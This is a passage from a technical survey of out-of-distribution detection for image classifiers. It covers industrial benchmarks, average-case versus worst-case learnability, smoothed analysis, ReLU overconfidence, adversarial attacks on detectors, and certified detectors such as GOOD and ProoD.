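An engineer would not have the list of true names, so the result with that list shows only what better words could achieve. General words from WordNet helped less because the method selects words far from the ID names, while these images are close to those names. On other test sets, such as iNaturalist plants, the WordNet list did much better than the list of close relatives, so the right words depend on which OOD images arrive.

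### Industrial images with fixed levels of difficulty

ICONIC-444, Krumpl and colleagues' dataset of falling food and other small objects, avoids contamination by controlling how the images are made. It contains 3.1 million images of 444 classes. The team bought or collected each material separately, passed one class at a time through the sorting machine and cleaned the machine after each run. The ID, near-OOD and far-OOD images were all taken with the same camera and lighting against the same blue background, so a detector cannot easily use these features to tell the groups apart. Separate runs could still leave small differences between classes, for example if the lighting drifted.

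The ID classes in the four tasks are 7 kinds of almond product, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 seeds and kernels, and 324 undamaged foods. Besides near-OOD foods and far-OOD objects, the benchmark has an "extreme" level of ordinary photographs from four other datasets and a "synthetic" level that imitates camera faults and damaged data. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the four tasks and two types of network.

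| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 88.1 | 94.0 | 99.99 | 99.9 |
| ViM | 85.5 | 93.6 | 97.1 | 96.4 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 84.3 | 92.5 | 96.3 | 94.0 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.9 | 85.9 | 81.0 | 77.7 |
| Energy | 77.6 | 84.7 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

The scores of detectors that use features rise from near to far to extreme, as intended. The energy score breaks this pattern because it does poorly on ordinary photographs.

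The levels are broad categories, and Krumpl and colleagues did not measure the similarity of individual classes. In the wheat task, the near-OOD data range from other grains to sweets and snacks. In the almond task, GRAM accepted 93.4% of rye flakes and 79.4% of blanched peanuts, even though its average near-OOD result is fairly good. It also accepted 31.6% of one type of glass shard, which it confused with pieces of almond shell.

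These results are strong evidence that differences in source don't produce most of the detectors' success. With the same camera and background, even the maximum softmax probability reaches about 80% on near-OOD data, close to its average on ImageNet-OOD, and the best detector does considerably better.

### How much of the measured success survives

The tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues let us compare the effects of cleaning and harder selection on the same networks. The table shows FPR95 and then AUROC, in percent, for the best of 21 detectors on each set.

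| Test images | ResNet-50 | EVA02 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eleven full sets | 56.7 / 84.5 | 22.6 / 93.9 |
| Cleaned samples of those sets, combined | 51.6 / 87.6 | 12.2 / 97.4 |
| NINCO | 59.4 / 86.5 | 16.9 / 96.7 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1 / 85.6 | 18.8 / 96.2 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2 / 74.2 | 65.0 / 84.2 |

Cleaning raises the AUROC by about three points for both networks, so contamination had made the detectors look worse than they were. Detectors also succeed on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, whose creators tried to remove contamination. These figures are somewhat optimistic for practical use, because they come from the best detector for each set, and choosing it requires the set's OOD labels. EVA02 was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD, although Bitterwolf and colleagues found that such pretraining did not especially help with the NINCO classes it covered.

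Selecting harder images affects the scores much more than cleaning does. By the rough bell-curve calculation used earlier, with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, EVA02's AUROC corresponds to an error rate of about 8% on the cleaned samples and 24% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Its advantage over ResNet-50 in FPR95 also shrinks, from about 40 points on the cleaned samples to 15 on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Better networks have helped most with images that were not especially easy to confuse with a known class.

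Easy benchmarks only partly explain the success of detectors. Construction mistakes do not account for their basic success, since correcting the most common one improves the results. The choice of OOD classes matters far more, because most test sets contain few images that people would confuse with a known class. Even when people did confuse the OOD images with a known class, detectors rank ID images above them far more often than chance. At the usual threshold, however, the best detector for EVA02 accepts about two out of three of these OOD images as ID.

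## Typical inputs, chosen inputs and the meaning of "average case"

Because a detector's results depend so heavily on how people select the test images, it matters which inputs count as typical. Garov and Chaudhuri did not define "average-case" when they suggested that practical detectors may be working with such samples. The phrase could mean any of the following:

- The inputs are random draws from a fixed OOD distribution.
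- The OOD distribution is itself a random draw from a population of possible shifts.
- Nobody chose the inputs to defeat the detector.

The learnability theorems treat inputs as random draws from a fixed OOD distribution. Their worst case is over the choice of distributions, not of a single input. In the gap proof, the OOD distribution always produces the same point, so a random draw is no easier than a chosen one.

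Without an attacker, the short theorem about a fixed detector does not apply, but the gap and no-free-lunch proofs still do, because their distributions are fixed before the algorithm draws its sample.

A population of shifts changes the quantity under study. Let $\Pi$ be a probability distribution over domains and $h_A$ the rule that algorithm $A$ returns. The theorems bound the worst expected risk, on the left below, whereas an average-case theory would bound the expression on the right:

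$$\sup_{D \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{E}\left[R^{\alpha}_D(h_A)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{D \sim \Pi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[R^{\alpha}_D(h_A)\right].$$

### Why averaging alone does not help

If every division of the input space into ID and OOD points is equally likely, an unseen point has a 50% chance of being OOD whatever the training sample contains, as in the million-point example. The no-free-lunch proof uses this fact to show that the average risk over random divisions is high, which means at least one division must have high risk. Averaging over these divisions therefore doesn't avoid the impossibility result.

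A uniform average is pessimistic because almost all divisions look like noise. Of the $2^{100}$ ways to divide 100 points on a line into ID and OOD, only about one in $10^{22}$ switches between the two five times or fewer. A realistic population would have to give such orderly divisions far more weight.

For a simple population of this kind, suppose ID and OOD points are equally common and each point on a line has the same label as the previous one with probability $s$. If all we know is that a point $k$ steps away is ID, the probability that a new point is also ID is

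$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + (2s-1)^k\right].$$

| Probability that neighbours share a label, $s$ | 1 step away | 10 steps away | 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 55% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 91% | 57% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

Every row averages over random divisions, and the top row weights all divisions equally. But training points are informative only when neighbours tend to share a label. That tendency is a kind of benign structure, so much of the average-case explanation is the structural explanation stated in terms of probability.

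The two explanations still treat exceptions differently. The positive theorems exclude hard pairs, whereas in a population hard pairs only have to be rare. A detector that errs on 5% of inputs for 99% of shifts and on 50% for the remaining shifts has an average error rate of 5.45% but a worst-case error rate of 50%.

This tolerance would also relax the separation assumption. The union-of-balls detector needs a distance $\tau$ that holds for every OOD source. If sources come from a population, a distance that holds for 95% of them would be enough to rule out OOD errors for those 95%, though the designer would still have to know that distance.

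### How the analysis of algorithms treats the same problem

Computer scientists met a similar puzzle with the simplex algorithm, which finds the best value of a linear objective under linear constraints. It is fast in practice, but some inputs make it take exponential time. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, explained this with a measure that lies between the worst case and the average. If $T(x)$ is the running time on input $x$, and $g$ is random Gaussian noise scaled by $\sigma$, the three measures are

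$$\max_x T(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}_x\left[T(x)\right], \qquad \max_x \mathbb{E}_g\left[T(x + \sigma g)\right].$$

In the last measure, called smoothed, an adversary chooses the input and then slight noise is added to it. Spielman and Teng proved that the simplex algorithm's smoothed running time is polynomial.

They had reason not to rely on a plain average. *Smoothed Complexity Theory* (2012) points out that random instances often have very special properties with high probability. According to *Smoothed Analysis for Distributed MIS* (2026), the distribution, typically uniform, may not reflect real inputs, and the result may depend mainly on which distribution is chosen. The uniform average over divisions has both weaknesses.

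Roughgarden (2020), in the introduction to *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms*, says that smoothed analysis can avoid worst-case inputs, especially isolated ones, without fitting a solution to one assumed distribution. For example, the 2-opt heuristic, a local search method, can take exponentially many steps in the worst case but has polynomial smoothed complexity.

Noise is not always enough to make OOD detection learnable. Suppose ID inputs are uniform on $[0, 1]$, and noise has spread the OOD inputs evenly over one tenth of that interval. When half of all inputs are OOD, a rule that flags this tenth has a risk of 5%, because it flags 10% of ID inputs and accepts no OOD inputs. But the training sample does not depend on which tenth the OOD inputs occupy. A detector that accepts a share $v$ of the interval flags $1-v$ of ID inputs and, averaged over the ten possible positions,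 accepts a share $v$ of OOD inputs. Its average risk is therefore 50% for every $v$.

Slight noise helps the simplex algorithm by moving an input away from rare bad configurations. A detector lacks information about where OOD inputs lie, and noise does not supply it. The smoothness theorems described earlier work because they also assume disjoint supports, and noise tends to make the supports overlap.

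### What the tested pairs reveal about other pairs

If real shifts come from a favourable population, benchmarks should give some evidence of this. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared detectors on 16 pairs built from three ID datasets and seven OOD datasets, using the same type of network throughout and no tuning on OOD images. They tested the maximum softmax probability, the Mahalanobis score and ODIN, which slightly changes the image and applies a temperature before computing the softmax. They also proposed POD, which uses the average squared feature distance to stored examples of each class. The table shows the number of pairs on which one detector had a higher AUROC than another.

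| Comparison | Full training set | 10% of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats maximum softmax | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis beats maximum softmax | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| POD beats Mahalanobis | 4 | 10 |

No detector performed best on every dataset pair, and the ranking of ODIN and Mahalanobis reversed when training data were scarce. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the reversal to the Mahalanobis covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few examples. The reversal persisted after tuning on OOD images, with Mahalanobis outperforming ODIN on 11 pairs with the full training set and on six with a tenth of it.

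The counts don't imply that the rankings are random. A detector facing an equally good rival would win 14 or more of 16 independent pairs only about 0.2% of the time. But these pairs reuse the same few datasets, so they provide much less evidence than 16 independent pairs would. The choice of pairs could also reverse the ranking, since testing only the four on which ODIN beat Mahalanobis with full data would give the opposite result from testing the other twelve.

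Tajwar and colleagues built two small two-dimensional datasets to show that the inconsistency is not just a result of implementation details. They compared the softmax confidence of a linear classifier with the distance to the nearest training point, and both methods classified all ID test points correctly. When the OOD points were far from the ID data and from the boundary between the classes, confidence had an AUROC of 0% and distance had an AUROC of 100%. When the OOD points were close to the boundary, beside a few stray ID points, confidence reached 100% and distance only 32.5%. Which score is better therefore depends on where the OOD data lie.

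Later studies found similar results. Seleznova and colleagues report that performance can vary greatly even between networks with the same architecture and ID dataset, and they cite earlier work in which the random training seed made a surprising difference. To avoid favouring their own detector, they used only networks and datasets that other researchers had publicly released. On industrial images, Krumpl and colleagues found that the better of two versions of ASH had a near-OOD AUROC of 78.9%, slightly below the 79.9% of the maximum softmax probability. ASH had clearly beaten that baseline on ImageNet-1K in the 2023 tests, but Krumpl and colleagues note that developers often design and validate methods like ASH on ImageNet.

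Even a perfect test record would be weak evidence that failures are rare. Suppose a detector did well on all 22 pairs in the 2023 tests, and those pairs were independent random draws from the population of shifts. If the detector fails on a share $q$ of that population, the probability of 22 successes is $(1-q)^{22}$, which stays above 5% until $q$ reaches about 13%. If the four ID datasets provide only four independent observations, $q$ could be as high as 53% by the same 5% cutoff.

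Researchers chose the pairs from existing datasets that seemed like reasonable tests, rather than drawing them at random. An application may receive a different mix of inputs, even without an attacker. For example, if a sieve removes everything larger or smaller than an almond before a camera inspects the stream, any stones that reach the camera will be almond-sized. A benchmark with stones of every size would overestimate how well a detector that relies on size works there.

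Tajwar and colleagues conclude that the out-of-distribution detection problem, as usually stated, is too broad. They recommend defining narrower settings in which detectors behave consistently and studying how a dataset's statistics affect each method. Under both proposals, researchers would describe the population of inputs before claiming that a detector works on it.

### Confidence far from the training data

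Some failures affect large regions of input space. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of classifier approaches full confidence in its answer as an input moves away from the training data in nearly any direction. The theorem covers networks built from linear layers and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero.

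1. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function plus a constant, $f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$.
2. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\beta$. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the point $\beta x$ eventually enters one region and stays there.
3. From then on, the difference between two logits is $\beta\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, one logit outgrows all the others for almost every direction $x$.
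4. The softmax probability of that class therefore tends to 1.

With two classes and a logit difference equal to $\beta$, the confidence is 73% at $\beta = 1$, 99.3% at $\beta = 5$ and 99.995% at $\beta = 10$. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 does not prevent high confidence, because the same confidences occur at values of $\beta$ ten times larger.

Random noise would not remove this failure, because inputs near the affected ones fail too. If OOD inputs were spread evenly over a large enough region, most of them would be far from the training data, and the maximum softmax probability would perform very badly on average.

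An image can't be scaled up indefinitely, because its pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. If its brightest value is 0.5, it can be multiplied by at most 2. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to bounded inputs. The theorem also concerns confidence, not distance. In the two-dimensional example by Tajwar and colleagues, the distance score separated the faraway points perfectly.

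A radial basis function network behaves differently. Each of its logits is a weighted sum of terms $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$, one for each training point $x_l$. Far from all training points, these terms and therefore the logits approach zero, so the classes become equally probable. Hein and colleagues posed the open problem of obtaining a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks.

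### Inputs chosen to defeat a detector

An attacker can turn occasional errors into reliable ones. Suppose a detector accepts 5% of the images from some OOD source. An attacker who can try 100 independent images from that source on the same detector, and send only the one with the highest score, has a 99.4% chance of getting an image through.

Small changes to a single image give an attacker many more options. For example, a score might add up 3,072 pixel values, each with a weight of 1 or −1. Random changes of 0.01, up or down, mostly cancel and typically move the total by about 0.55. If an attacker chooses every change to push the total in the same direction, the total moves by 30.7. Real networks are not this simple, but the example shows how a detector can tolerate random noise and still fail on a chosen change of the same size.

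Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, found that slight changes to ID and OOD images could easily fool the leading detectors of the time, even though the changes left the images' meaning intact. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, measured the effect of changing only the OOD images, moving each pixel value by at most 1% of its range. The table gives the AUROC (in percent) of the classifier's confidence before and after the change.

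| ID data | OOD data | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 93.8 → 0.3 | 97.3 → 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 81.9 → 0.2 | 92.3 → 0.0 |
| Nine animal groups from ImageNet | Flowers | 92.3 → 0.5 | 96.9 → 0.2 |
| Nine animal groups from ImageNet | Aircraft | 92.6 → 0.0 | 99.7 → 0.4 |

An AUROC near 0% is far worse than guessing. It means the networks assigned higher confidence to the altered OOD images than to nearly all genuine ID images. Outlier exposure improved ordinary detection in every row but gave essentially no protection against the altered images.

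Meinke and colleagues limit the attacker to small changes because a worst case over all OOD images would be uninformative. A single image that the network accepts with high confidence would bring the measure close to zero. The short theorem about a fixed detector also depends on being free to choose any OOD input.

Given these results, any explanation of why such detectors succeed must include the absence of an attacker. That absence is not a sufficient explanation, because the same detectors also wrongly accept many unaltered images, such as the close relatives of known classes in Fi-ImageNet-1k.

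Training on altered outliers helps, but researchers can easily overestimate how much. Meinke and colleagues retested two such defences, ACET and ATOM, with stronger attacks and found them much less robust than earlier tests had suggested. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and altered images of house numbers as the outliers, the AUROC was 4.6% for ACET and 24.1% for ATOM. A retrained version of ATOM reached 67.0% on CIFAR-100, but its accuracy on known classes was 68.3%, compared with 77.4% for ordinary training. Such tests give only an upper bound on a detector's robustness, because a better attack might lower the result further.

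### What certified detectors guarantee

A certified detector comes with a proof that no permitted change can raise the confidence above a stated limit. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained such limits by combining a classifier with two density models, one for ID data and one for a broad collection of other images. If the two sources are equally common, the probability of class $y$ among $M$ classes becomes

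$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{class}}(y \mid x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{1}{M}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians, and every component of $p_{\text{out}}$ is wider than every component of $p_{\text{in}}$. Far from the training data, $p_{\text{out}}$ is therefore much larger than $p_{\text{in}}$, and all classes become almost equally probable, even if the classifier is a ReLU network. Suppose one-dimensional data has ten classes, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are Gaussians with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2. The confidence can be as high as 70% at the centre, but at a distance of 4 it is at most 10.4%, close to the 10% minimum for ten classes.

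The same densities also limit confidence throughout a ball around a given point. When Meinke and Hein searched such balls around images of pure noise, every other detector they tested failed on at least one dataset. But Gaussian mixtures are too crude to separate realistic images, so this method gives no useful guarantee for OOD images that resemble the ID data.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, certified such images by calculating the range of possible values at each layer of the network. If each pixel may vary within a small range, arithmetic gives lower and upper limits for every number in the next layer. For a unit that computes $\max\{0, 2a - 3b\}$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.2, the output must lie between 0.2 and 0.9. Repeating this for each layer gives an upper limit on the final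 confidence. Their training method, GOOD, lowers that limit on a large set of outlier images. With GOOD, a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on one photograph of a chimpanzee was guaranteed to stay below 22.7% under every permitted change.

Detectors with the guarantee perform somewhat worse on ordinary inputs when the ID and OOD data are similar. The table shows AUROC in percent for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, with attacks that change pixel values by at most 1% of their range. No attack within this limit can push the detector's AUROC below the guaranteed value.

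| Training method | Unaltered images | After the strongest attack tried | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| GOOD, certifying the easiest 80% of outliers | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD, certifying all outliers | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

Some of the outlier images showed CIFAR-10 classes, so forcing low confidence around all the outliers also reduced confidence on genuine ID images. This explains the low value in the last row. The conflict almost disappears when the two kinds of data are clearly distinct. With house numbers as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, GOOD had an AUROC of 99.7% on unaltered images and a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% for changes of up to 3%. A classifier of handwritten digits that received handwritten letters was at the other extreme. Its AUROC was 99.0% on unaltered letters, but the guaranteed value for changes of up to 30% was only 3.3%.

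Interval limits become loose in deep networks, so GOOD requires a fairly shallow classifier, with an accuracy of about 90% on CIFAR-10. Meinke and colleagues removed this cost in 2021 with ProoD, which leaves the classifier free and certifies a separate small network. If $q(x)$ is that network's estimate of the probability that $x$ is ID, the combined confidence over $K$ classes satisfies

$$\max_y p(y \mid x) \le \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,q(x).$$

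With ten classes, a certificate that $q$ stays below 0.2 keeps the confidence below 28%, however wrong the main classifier is. On CIFAR-10, ProoD's accuracy was 95.0%, the same as with ordinary training. With house numbers as the out-of-distribution images, its AUROC was 98.3% on unaltered images and 54.1% after the strongest attack tried, and the guaranteed lower bound was 53.3%. With the nine animal groups as the in-distribution images, the guaranteed AUROC was between 57% and 68% for flowers, aircraft and cars. A constraint on the small network's output weights also makes the confidence fall towards $1/K$ far from the training data, which addresses the problem Hein and colleagues found.

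A guaranteed AUROC of 53% is a large improvement on zero but only slightly better than random scoring. Meinke and colleagues add that no current method, including their own, could usefully guarantee the false positive rate at a fixed threshold, which an operator would need. ProoD also requires a suitable set of training outliers and does not protect against changes to ID images.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) certifies robustness to changes measured by their total Euclidean size instead of the largest change to any pixel. The method works with any architecture and needs no additional training. They report that, averaged over all detection measures, it scored about 13% higher than earlier approaches on CIFAR-10 and 5% higher on CIFAR-100. Researchers were still working on robust detection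 in 2024, when *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* appeared. The 2026 comparison of 22 detectors by Krumpl and colleagues covers simulated camera faults and damaged data but not changes chosen to defeat a detector, so it does not establish whether newer detectors resist such changes better.

Each of these certificates applies to a particular OOD image. It limits how far the confidence can rise when someone alters that image, but it does not ensure that the confidence was low to begin with. GOOD and ProoD kept their guarantees above zero on OOD datasets absent from training, but this is an experimental finding about those datasets. An engineer has no certificate for a new, untested source until its images arrive, and the impossibility theorems still apply.
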